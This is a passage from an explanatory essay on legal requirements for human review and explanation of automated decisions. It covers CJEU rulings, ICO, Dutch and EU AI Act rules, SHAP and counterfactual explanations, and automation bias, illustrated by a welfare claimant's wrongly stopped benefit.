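Rerunning the model is still useful in a review. The reviewer can see how much the wrong entry mattered, and if the same employer sent in late reports for four hundred workers, rerunning the model is by far the quickest way to get most of them paid again. The ICO recommends that controllers analyse the outcomes of their reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. An office that kept finding late reports behind its mismatches should change how the database records them, so that claimants don't have to complain one by one. But the ICO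 does not accept a controller's own spot checks as a substitute for review on request, because the right belongs to the person affected, who decides when to use it.

### Objective criteria: the passenger-data judgment

A reviewer can be well trained and well informed and still have no standard to decide by. The leading EU case on this point is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerns an EU directive on passenger name records (PNR). Under the directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which compares the data with police databases and with criteria it has set in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the scheme, and the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

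The scheme's automated check was wrong about five out of six of the people it flagged, according to the Commission's own assessment, cited by EDRi in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*. The judges accepted the scheme on the basis that people would check each match. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes them as saying that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends" on this verification working properly.

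That puts a heavy load on the reviewers. Suppose the computer flags 600 passengers, 500 of them wrongly. If the reviewers judge 90% of each group correctly, they report 50 wrongly flagged passengers to the police, along with 90 correctly flagged ones. More than a third of the people they report (50 of 140) are false alarms, even though the reviewers were right nine times out of ten.

The CJEU therefore requires member states to lay down clear and precise rules to guide the reviewers. Each unit must have objective criteria by which its staff can verify whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing is free of discrimination. The unit may not pass the match on if the review gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion, or gives reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. It must document the human review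 along with the automated processing. The authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the computer's.

For the welfare office, a comparable criterion might be that nobody stops a payment over an income mismatch before comparing the payslips with the employer's reports, month by month. Two reviewers who followed it would probably reach the same result, and a judge could later check whether they had followed it. However, a list of criteria can become another formula, and a reviewer who works through it may overlook a violent partner just as the model did. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to add factors they consider relevant. Criteria can allow this if they set only the minimum a reviewer must do.

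The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. The directive refers to criteria set in advance, which such systems lack. The judges' other reason has wider implications. If nobody can find out why a program produced a match, the individual review may become redundant, and the passenger may lose an effective remedy in court. Training would not help a reviewer in that position. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is less strict. It thinks meaningful intervention can generally work well with rule-based algorithms. It sees the opacity of machine learning as a possible problem, but mentions techniques under development that may provide enough insight.

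*Ligue des droits humains* interprets the PNR directive, so it does not bind a welfare office or a bank. But it is the most demanding of the main European texts about what guides the reviewer, and it rests on the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also apply when a welfare office acts under EU data protection law. The judges were less demanding about independence, because they allowed the unit's own staff to review the automated matches. When the police want passenger data later on, a court or an independent third-party authority must as a rule approve the request first.

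### Knowledge, authority, access and working conditions

The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. This covers several requirements, and a reviewer can meet one but not another.

*Knowledge* has at least four parts, as the claimant's case shows: the field (how payroll reports work), the system (what its inputs mean and how often it is wrong), enough statistics to interpret an error rate, and the law. Experienced benefit officers will usually know the field and the law, but a course on the software would have to teach them the rest. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also expects training to cover human bias and the effect of a decision on the person. It cites an Austrian judgment as requiring controllers to train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results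 uncritically.

*Authority* means that the reviewer can change the result, which SCHUFA's credit experts cannot do for a refused loan. Formal power is not enough. The Dutch consultation document describes an intermediary that handles insurance claims and instructs its reviewers not to find for the policyholder too often. Under that instruction, reviewers could approve any single claim but not all the claims that deserved approval.

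*Access* covers the original documents, the system's inputs and a way of contacting the person affected. It also includes a practical way to enter a correction, which the manager with the misdirected alert did not have. The reviewer doesn't need every item of data. Algorithms may use hundreds or thousands of data points, more than anyone can take in, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that too much information, like too little, makes a sound decision harder.

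*Working conditions* include time, independence and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announces the final guidance, lists time pressure and an unclear system among the things that can affect the outcome. The consultation document cautions about daily targets but sets no minimum review time because "there is no ideal time unit". On penalties, it cites the Polish employment service, which profiled jobseekers and let its advisers correct the profiles. A trainer warned advisers not to, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers rarely made corrections. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, also notes that operators may lack the independence or confidence to use their powers, according to Simmons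 & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

Protecting reviewers from punishment is hard to reconcile with checking their work. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to be free to contradict the algorithm without being punished for a mistake, but it insists that this does not free them from all consequences and that the controller should be able to assess the quality of their reviews. It concedes that monitoring can discourage people from questioning the system. Checking approvals as often as overrides would partly address this. In the Polish service, according to the trainer, only corrections attracted attention, so advisers could avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the system.

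### One reviewer or a team?

Few people know benefit law, payroll practice and machine learning equally well. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens admits that evaluating an algorithm can be more complex than making the decision, and that a specialist such as a doctor may be unable to master both. For such cases it proposes a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide about individuals work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. A team can also share the mental strain of decisions with serious consequences. The proposal resembles the competent unit that Frenay and Poullet wanted.

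How much the reviewer must understand about the model depends on what he is deciding. In the claimant's case, the question is whether she earned more than €1,400, and an officer with her payslips can settle that without knowing what a model weight is. One of the Dutch authority's questions for controllers is whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. The claimant's reviewer could, and he could ignore the score altogether.

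Someone who reviews a loan refusal is in a weaker position. He cannot look up whether the applicant will repay over the next five years. He may find that a recorded debt belongs to somebody else, but after correcting it he still has to predict repayment, and the model may well be better at that than he is. If he departs from the score, he needs to know what it left out and whether the omission matters for this applicant. That requires real knowledge of the model, or a colleague who has it. The Dutch authority observes that a reviewer without insight into the algorithm would essentially have to re-evaluate the entire process. That may take an hour in a benefit case, but it may be impossible in a credit case.

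When a team reviews a decision, it can become unclear who is responsible. Uber's reviews were not meaningful even though a second person signed off on them. A sensible division would give one named person the power to decide, the duty to hear the claimant, and a specialist to consult about the model. The specialist could answer many of the reviewers' questions once for all cases, in a short document on the model's inputs, error rates and known weaknesses.

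When an organisation assigns responsibility to a named reviewer, that person may end up responsible for the whole decision process. Several participants in the Dutch consultation asked how to prevent this. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, some warned that organisations were shifting accountability to individual reviewers for errors caused by broader organisational choices. They added that a reviewer's presence can make a system look legitimate while making it less accountable. The claimant's reviewer did not choose the threshold of 0.75 or the rule that books late wages in the wrong month. The people who did should answer for those choices, while he can answer for how he handled her case.

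### What the main texts require

Three other laws describe the person who oversees or reviews automated decisions. In the EU's AI Act, Article 14(4) requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to understand and override it, and Article 26(2) requires them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* takes this to mean that oversight must be substantive, not merely procedural.

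The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers couriers, drivers and others who get their work through an app. Article 10 concerns the staff who oversee a platform's automated systems, and Article 11 concerns explanations and reviews of individual decisions. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions in several fields, including lending and employment. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result.

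Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) briefly summarises the final Dutch guidance. The consultation document has the same main headings as this summary but is more detailed. The summary's verbs "mandates" and "demands" overstate the guidance's force, since the authority presented it as practical help for organisations.

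| Text | Knowledge | Authority | Information | Working conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 (2018) | "Competence", without a definition | To change the decision | All relevant data, including what the person adds | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias | To disregard, override or reverse the output | The output and means of interpreting it; no duty to hear the person | "Necessary support" |
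| ICO draft guidance (March 2026) | "Suitably trained and qualified" to understand outputs, limitations and risks | "Discretion and authority to alter the decision" | Original facts, the system's data and the person's new evidence | No minimum time; the controller must act within one month, or three in some cases |
| Dutch guidance (July 2025), as summarised by Digital Policy Alert | Adequate AI literacy | Genuine authority to override | All relevant factors, beyond the algorithm's inputs | Appropriate timing and manageable workloads |
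| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Necessary competence and training | To override automated decisions | A contact person discusses the facts and reasons with the worker | Enough staff; protection from dismissal and discipline for those who oversee the system; reply to a review request within two weeks |
| California's rule on human appeals | Know how to interpret and use the output | To change the decision | Must consider what the person submits; may consider other sources | Nothing specific |
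| Passenger-data judgment (CJEU) | Clear rules and objective criteria to guide the reviewer | Authorities prefer the human result where applicable | Records of the automated processing and the human review | Nothing specific |

All these texts give weight to the human's judgement, and nearly all expressly require authority to depart from the output. They differ most on working conditions. Only the Platform Work Directive legally protects people from their employer when they contradict the system. That protection, in Article 10, covers staff who oversee and evaluate the system, and Article 11 does not expressly extend it to the contact person who discusses a decision with the worker.

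The AI Act requires the most understanding of the system and the least understanding of the person being profiled. Someone could meet every item in Article 14(4) without knowing any benefit law or ever speaking to a claimant. California's rule has the opposite weakness, because the reviewer must consider what the consumer submits but can choose whether to look at the original records.

The ICO's draft comes closest to describing the review the claimant needed, but much of it is advice. In its guidance, the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects organisations to do unless they have a good reason not to. Under the draft, the controller *must* provide a review that could change the decision, and the reviewer *should* have training, authority and access to the relevant data. A controller whose reviewer lacked one of these would have to argue that the review was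 still genuine.

### What the texts leave open

None of these texts requires a particular qualification or examination, so a controller decides for itself whether its reviewer is "suitably trained". None sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per day. The deadlines of two weeks and one month limit how long the person has to wait, and an office with too few staff could meet them by spending less time on each case. No text sets an error rate above which a reviewer counts as incompetent, or generally requires the reviewer to be someone other than the officer who approved the original decision. The AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, and with exceptions.

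Some of this restraint is reasonable. Half an hour may be too long for reviewing a parking permit decision and far too short for a disability benefit, and an exam on machine learning would reveal little about whether a reviewer can talk to a frightened claimant. But a regulator could still require each controller to set its own minimum review time, test its reviewers on cases with known answers, and publish the results. The Dutch document includes relevant questions about how much time reviewers have and how many cases they assess each day, but it does not specify which answers would be unacceptable.

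Enforcement has not settled the question either. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million, almost 2% of its worldwide turnover for 2025, for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts, as the law firm Mills & Reeve reports in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people, and the authority found that no human had assessed the cases, according to National Law Review. The fine is therefore a strong warning to companies that have no reviewer, but it gives little guidance to companies whose reviewers have, say, an hour's training and two minutes for each file.

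## What should the reviewer explain to the person affected?

When the reviewer closes the claimant's file, he knows why her payments stopped and why they should have continued. She knows only what the office chooses to tell her. It could give her any of three explanations:

- *The general explanation*: how the system works for everybody. The office scores each claimant for fraud risk from records of income, addresses and bank accounts, and payments stop above a threshold.
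- *The result explanation*: why the system gave her this score. Three entries raised it to 0.81, and one of them was a mismatch in her wages for March and April.
- *The review explanation*: why the reviewer confirmed or changed the result. He compared her payslips with her employer's reports and found that she had earned less than the limit in both months.

The general explanation is the same for every claimant, so it could not have shown her the problem with her wages. A result explanation could have, and she might then have sent in her payslips on the day her payments stopped. The review explanation matters most to people the reviewer turns down, because they have to decide whether to appeal.

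Most laws put these duties on the organisation, not the reviewer. The GDPR and its British version bind the controller, the AI Act binds the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system), and the EU's consumer credit rules bind the lender. If the reviewer sends the claimant a useless letter, the office is responsible. But the office depends on the reviewer for the review explanation, because only he knows what he found. For the result explanation it needs the system's records, because nobody can reconstruct a score from payslips.

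The law is clearest about the general explanation. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, a controller that takes solely automated decisions must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets them ask for it later. No article of the GDPR expressly mentions a review explanation. In its draft guidance, the ICO tells British controllers to record how the human reviewed a decision, but does not expressly tell them to send that record to the person affected. The claimant could rely on administrative law, which usually requires public authorities to give reasons, but a rejected job applicant often has no such alternative.

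For years, lawyers disagreed about whether "the logic involved" also entitles someone to a result explanation. The CJEU answered in February 2025.

### The €10 phone contract

A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, argued that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it added nothing after losing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, thought this explanation was enough.

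The agency had told CK little, and even that was suspect, because the score it sent her showed very good credit standing while its actual profile of her had led to the refusal. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert wanted the agency to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

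The Vienna judges asked whether the GDPR went that far. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU began with the wording of Article 15, which differs between languages. The Dutch text, for example, refers to "useful" information, while the Czech and Polish texts use words for "logic" that mean "procedure" and "principles". The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. It held that CK could require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, mainly because people who do not understand why a decision went against them cannot properly give their view of it or contest it.

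The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The controller cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The weights of a neural network with 23 million parameters would not help the claimant, but her score is a sum of four numbers, and that formula would probably help her if it came with a sentence about each number.

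The CJEU also said that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible. In such an explanation, the agency would tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. The judges did not require a counterfactual for profiling of this kind, and they did not say that any true counterfactual would be enough.

They were less helpful about how CK could check the explanation she received. The right to a copy of her data lets her see whether the data are correct, but not whether the agency has described its procedure truthfully. The expert's list of other scores might have shown that, but it would contain other people's data and possibly trade secrets. When access conflicts with such interests, the controller must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides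 how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The agency can no longer decide for itself that its secret outweighs CK's right. But she may have to trust a judge who has seen information she has not, and she has to start proceedings first. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the agency had lost its case in Austria, and only told the Vienna court how to continue. The ruling also dealt only with the agency, so CK would have had to ask the phone company why a €10 contract required such a good score.

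### How far the ruling settles the dispute

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a recent overview, separates the question of whether a person has a right to an explanation from the question of what must be explained. The case against such a right came from the structure of the GDPR. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22(3) lists the other safeguards from that recital but omits this one, and a recital alone cannot create a right. In addition, Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains the data, often before any decision is made, so their phrase "the logic involved" could refer only to the general logic of the system. On this view, the phrase should have the same meaning in Article 15.

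The argument for a right to an explanation is that a person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, when there is a result to explain, and that a right to contest is of little use without reasons. The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. Eight months after the ruling, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) still called the right implicit. That description is fair, since the articles never use the word "explanation", but national courts have to follow the CJEU's interpretation.

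The ruling does not answer an older, more practical objection. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (posted in 2025 but written some years earlier) reports that many scholars doubted the right would be effective, because so many decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules on automation. The judgment concerns solely automated decisions, so the office could try to use an officer's thirty-second approval to refuse the claimant an explanation as well. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 does not have this gap. As the same paper points out, it gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, whether or not the decision is solely automated. Principle 5.7 of the 2021 recommendation is similar. However, the Convention is a treaty and binds states, so a claimant would still need a separate rule that obliges the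 welfare office to explain its decision.

### Explanations when a human took part

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the AI Act requires a deployer to give the person affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This duty covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III and applies when the deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of such a system, whether or not a human took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

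The Article 86 right is narrower than the GDPR right in one respect, since an explanation of the system's role need not include how it arrived at a score of 0.81. But "the main elements of the decision taken" should include what the officer added, so Article 86 comes closer than the GDPR to requiring an explanation of the review. The right is subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and it applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides it.

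It is unclear whether the claimant could use Article 86 yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed section 1. An office could therefore argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027.

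Article 18(8) of Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 gives borrowers a separate right to an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The directive treats this explanation as part of the human intervention that a borrower can request, so the borrower should be able to get reasons and a review from the same person. The directive applies in full from 20 November 2026, according to *Consumer Credit Directive 2.0* (Huertas, 2024).

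Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. That is probably right for loans the directive covers, but the words "only to the extent" suggest that Article 86 could still apply to other credit.

In the UK, people do not have to ask for the result explanation. The ICO's draft says a controller *must* give "information about decisions" for every solely automated significant decision. It must also explain how to challenge the decision, and *should* do so when it tells the person the result. The information has to concern this person's actual outcome, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. It should name the factors that contributed to the decision, and state whether profiling played a part and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. For a loan, the ICO suggests giving details of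 the data used, the period they covered, the system's decision and the risk factors it identified. For the claimant, the period, "March and April", would have been the most useful detail in the letter.

Two German regulators have fined companies for explaining too little. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000, according to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). Software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not answer adequately when they asked why. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the company accepted it. In 2023, the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in a similar case, according to the Enforcement Tracker database. The Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions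 "in a valid and comprehensible manner" (IAPP, *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*).

In both cases the regulator acted on the missing explanation, so it did not have to prove that the refusal itself was wrong. The privacy organisation noyb is using the same duty to explain against the credit agency CRIF, whose explanations of its scoring logic noyb considers cursory or inadequate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

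### Feature contributions and counterfactuals

Two methods can turn a score into reasons. A *feature contribution* states how much each entry added to the result. A counterfactual states what the result would have been with a different entry. The claimant's model makes both easy to calculate:

score = 0.30 + (0.19 × mismatch) + (0.22 × addresses) + (0.10 × shared account)

Each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The contributions are the weights: 0.19, 0.22 and 0.10. To get the counterfactual for the mismatch, we change that factor to 0, and the score falls to 0.62. The drop equals the mismatch's contribution, whatever the other two factors are. The two methods always agree in this way when a model adds up its factors.

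They can disagree when factors *interact*, meaning that one of them counts for more when another is present. Suppose a different model treats mismatches and house moves as mildly suspicious separately but very suspicious together:

score = 0.30 + (0.05 × mismatch) + (0.08 × addresses) + (0.10 × shared account) + (0.28 × mismatch × addresses)

The claimant again scores 0.81, but it is no longer obvious how much of this comes from the mismatch, because the 0.28 belongs to two factors jointly. SHAP, a commonly used method, essentially adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. The mismatch adds 0.05 if it comes before the addresses and 0.33 if it comes after, an average of 0.19. The addresses add 0.08 if they come before the mismatch and 0.36 if they come after, an average of 0.22.

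| | Model that only adds | Model with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the mismatch | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Contribution of the three addresses | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Contribution of the shared account | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with all three factors | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Score without the mismatch | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The claimant's letter would list the same contributions under either model. If she subtracted 0.19 from 0.81, she would get 0.62, which is correct for the first model but not for the second, where the score without the mismatch is 0.48. At a threshold of 0.75, the error would not matter, because both scores are below it. At a threshold of 0.60, she would conclude that the mismatch did not change the outcome, but under the second model it did.

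The counterfactual is the safer of the two for telling someone what changed the outcome, but there is rarely only one. In the original model, the claimant would also have stayed below 0.75 without the three addresses (0.59) or without the shared account (0.71). An office that did not want to hear from her could truthfully write that her payments would have continued if she had moved house less often, which would give her nothing to act on. Górski similarly distinguishes counterfactuals from *actionable recourse*, which names a step the person can take. A man of 55 cannot act on being told that the bank would have lent to him at 50, but he may be able to cancel a credit card.

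### A poor explanation and a good one

Here is a letter the claimant might receive:

> Our system assessed your claim using several risk factors and found a high risk of irregularity, so we have stopped your payments. An officer has reviewed the assessment and agrees with it.

It names no factor, no period and no evidence, so the only reply she can make is that she is honest. The sentence about the officer makes matters worse, because it suggests that someone has already dealt with whatever she might say. A better letter, after the review, could read:

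> On 2 June we stopped your payments because our computer system gave your claim a fraud-risk score of 0.81. Payments stop above 0.75. Nobody on our staff had looked at your claim before then. Every claim starts at 0.30. Yours went up by 0.19 because your wages for March and April did not match our records, by 0.22 because you have had three addresses recently, and by 0.10 because you share a bank account. Without the mismatch, your score would have been 0.62 and your payments would have continued. I have now checked your payslips and spoken to your employer. You earned €1,150 a month in March and April. Your employer sent us the March figure late, and we recorded both months' wages under April. You were below the limit of €1,400 in both months and you declared all your wages, so we had no legal ground to stop your payments. Your addresses and your shared account do not change that. I have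 corrected the record. Your payments restart this week, and we will pay you everything we owe you since 2 June. If anything in this letter is wrong, you can call me on the number above. The enclosed sheet explains how to appeal.

The office could have written the first two paragraphs from the system's records alone and sent them on 2 June with a request for payslips. The third paragraph is the review explanation. It does not mention the violent partner the claimant told the reviewer about, because other people may open her post and the decision does not depend on that information.

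If the reviewer had upheld the result, the third paragraph would have needed the most care. He would have had to name a legal ground for stopping the benefit and the evidence for it, such as a second wage she had not declared, because "Your score remains high" would not justify the decision. Górski argues that the right to an explanation should always include such a justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it, and thinks that technical explanations cover only the first. He warns that an organisation can comply formally by giving people weights and formulas that mean nothing to them, which he calls "a form of regulatory fiction".

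His argument works very well for the claimant. If the law had required the office to state its legal ground on 2 June, somebody would have had to look for one, and there was none. The argument is weaker for a loan, because a lender may refuse for many reasons and the applicant has no right to the money. Even so, the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and a lender can at least show that it did so.

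### What an explanation can prove

Suppose another claimant has the same three entries and really is hiding income. Her score is also 0.81, and without the mismatch it would also have been 0.62. The result explanation is true of both women because it describes the model, so it cannot show which of them the office has treated wrongly.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, develop this point formally. In their notation, y is the fact that the office wants to know (1 if the claimant has committed fraud, 0 if she has not). The office cannot observe y. It has recorded data x̃, a model p̂ that turns those data into an estimated probability, and a threshold τ. It stops payments if

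p̂(x̃) > τ

The decision can be wrong because the recorded data are wrong, because the model estimates poorly from correct data, or because an estimate that is sound for the group does not fit this person. Contributions and counterfactuals describe only how the model's estimate, p̂, changes with the inputs.

People can still use such an explanation to find something odd. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems absurd, and she may suspect an error. But Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if her intuition is right, it proves only that the model is wrong for somebody with data close to hers. The bank can concede this and still maintain that it judged her own application correctly.

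They identify three kinds of evidence that should make a controller reverse a decision by its own standards:

- *Incorrect feature values.* The data are wrong, and correcting them would change the decision.
- *Neglected overruling evidence.* A fact outside the model's data settles the question.
- *Predictive multiplicity.* Other models with equally good support give the same person a different result.

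The claimant's payslips serve two of these purposes. They correct the April entry, which removes the mismatch, and they show that she earned less than the limit. From "without the mismatch, 0.62", she can work out which documents to look for. Predictive multiplicity would help her if the office had tested a second, equally accurate model that gave her 0.70, because it would then struggle to defend stopping her payments based on the first. But she would need the office to tell her about the second model, and Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence against themselves. They also argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to evidence of all three kinds.

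Their framework takes the controller's own principles as given, so it does not help someone who thinks 0.75 is too low a threshold for cutting off a poor person's income. It is also of little use against discrimination, which a single explanation rarely reveals. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a bank's website that turns a customer down. She cannot see whether it refuses a disproportionate share of women, and she could not find out from a full account of her own score.

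### Explanations that do not match the model

CK received an explanation that did not fit the decision against her. This can happen without bad faith, because some methods explain a complicated model by approximating it. LIME, for example, builds a simpler *surrogate* model that approximates the complicated one for cases close to the person's own, and reports the surrogate's weights. If the approximation is poor, the person receives a clear explanation of a model that nobody used to decide her case. The CJEU's words "actually applied" should rule this out, but she cannot tell from the letter whether it has happened.

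Before the controller writes that the claimant would have scored 0.62 without the mismatch, it can check the figure by changing that entry and running the real model. The check takes seconds, and an office could automate it for every letter. The ICO recommends that controllers be able to verify the results of automated decisions and keep an audit trail of the key decision points or factors, which would supply the numbers.

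Testing does not help when several explanations are accurate. SHAP's 0.19 and the 0.33 fall when the mismatch is removed are both correct for the interacting model, and the original model has three correct counterfactuals. The controller chooses among them and has an interest in choosing the one that leads to the fewest complaints. A regulator could limit that choice by requiring controllers to list every entry that would have changed the outcome on its own, starting with those the person can check against her own documents.

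A language model could write such letters at almost no cost, but they could be wrong in a new way. If the office gave the model only the score and the benefit rules, it might well write that the claimant's income exceeded €1,400. That is a plausible reason for stopping a benefit, but it is false and played no part in her score. The office can reduce this risk by supplying the entries and numbers from its records, using the model only to put them into words, and having someone check the letter against the records. A language model should not write the review explanation from the file alone, because it would invent the reviewer's reasons.

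The problem is harder when a language model produces the score itself. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs and rank applicants. They found that a company building such a system may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. The employer using the system may then be unable to oversee it properly, and applicants suffer the consequences. The employer could also owe a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86 that it cannot give. Since the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse under the GDPR, the cautious course is to avoid using a system for these decisions unless the supplier can explain the system's results.

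### Telling honest people without helping fraudsters

The good letter could also help a fraudster, because it reveals that a shared bank account adds 0.10 to the score and that payments stop above 0.75. Someone with a score of 0.81 could open a separate account, drop to 0.71 and go on hiding income. If many people did this, shared accounts would no longer help predict fraud, and the model would become less accurate for everyone.

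Some details are riskier to disclose than others. A fraudster can easily change bank accounts, but he can't easily make his employer's reports match a false declaration. The weights and the threshold would help him plan, while the claimant can manage without them if she knows which entries counted. The office could therefore write: "Your wages for March and April do not match our records. This alone changed the result. Please send us your payslips for both months." This explanation omits the weights and the threshold but still gives her what she needs to clear her name. It would be less satisfactory for someone who wanted to challenge the weights.

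A state that wants to withhold more needs a law under Article 23 of the GDPR. That law must be necessary and proportionate, and it must respect the essence of the person's rights. Where relevant, it must also set out its scope, safeguards against abuse, and people's right to be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. The CJEU has rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. Its method is to let a court or regulator see the protected information and decide what to pass on. This would also suit fraud controls, but it would be too slow for an ordinary claimant who needs her rent money this month.

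### Can people use what they are told?

An explanation may make people more willing to accept a result without helping them to judge it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people making decisions with a model's help were more likely to accept its output when given an explanation, whether or not the output was correct. They also struggled to interpret information about uncertainty. Claimants may react differently. A claimant has a strong motive to find a mistake, and she knows her own wages. But she also has less training than most officials and may be frightened of the office, and a confidently worded letter full of decimals could persuade her that there was a good reason for the result.

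Explanations for people in her position have received less study. Freiesleben and colleagues describe wide agreement that contesting algorithmic decisions remains under-researched, especially on the technical side. An office could test the two letters by giving volunteers an invented claimant's papers with one wrong entry, sending each version of the letter to half of them, and counting how many found the error and sent back the right payslip. It would learn more this way than by asking readers whether a letter was clear, since the poor letter above is perfectly clear.

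## Do reviewers notice when the system is wrong?

The claimant's reviewer found the late report because he asked for her payslips. Another officer with the same training and access might have stopped at the mismatch and confirmed the result in good faith. How well review protects people depends on how often reviewers investigate further, as the first officer did. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1990s, and the results vary more than the term "automation bias" suggests.

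### How people come to accept a wrong output

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong output despite contradictory evidence. For example, an officer might confirm the suspension even though the payslips in front of him contradict it. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert. Suppose the office's software normally flags late employer reports but doesn't flag this one, so the officer doesn't compare the dates.

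Alberdi et al. (2009) think it is a misunderstanding to describe such officers as "over-reliant" on the computer, because several different mechanisms can produce the same error and training does not address all of them. An officer may never look at the payslips, or he may look and give them too little weight. He may even be reasoning correctly. If the software catches most late reports, the absence of a warning is evidence that the employer reported on time, and an officer who relies on it will usually be right, although he will still miss the claimant's case.

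A number can also influence someone who does examine the evidence. Psychologists call this *anchoring*: people start from a figure they have seen and adjust it too little. A simple way to describe it is

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × score

where w is the weight the officer gives to the score. If the file alone would have led him to put the risk of fraud at 0.20, and w is 0.5, he ends up at 0.505 after seeing the 0.81. He hasn't obeyed the computer, and he may sincerely believe that he made up his own mind. Some weight on the score is sensible if the score is informative. The trouble is that he may give the same weight to a score based on a wrong entry.

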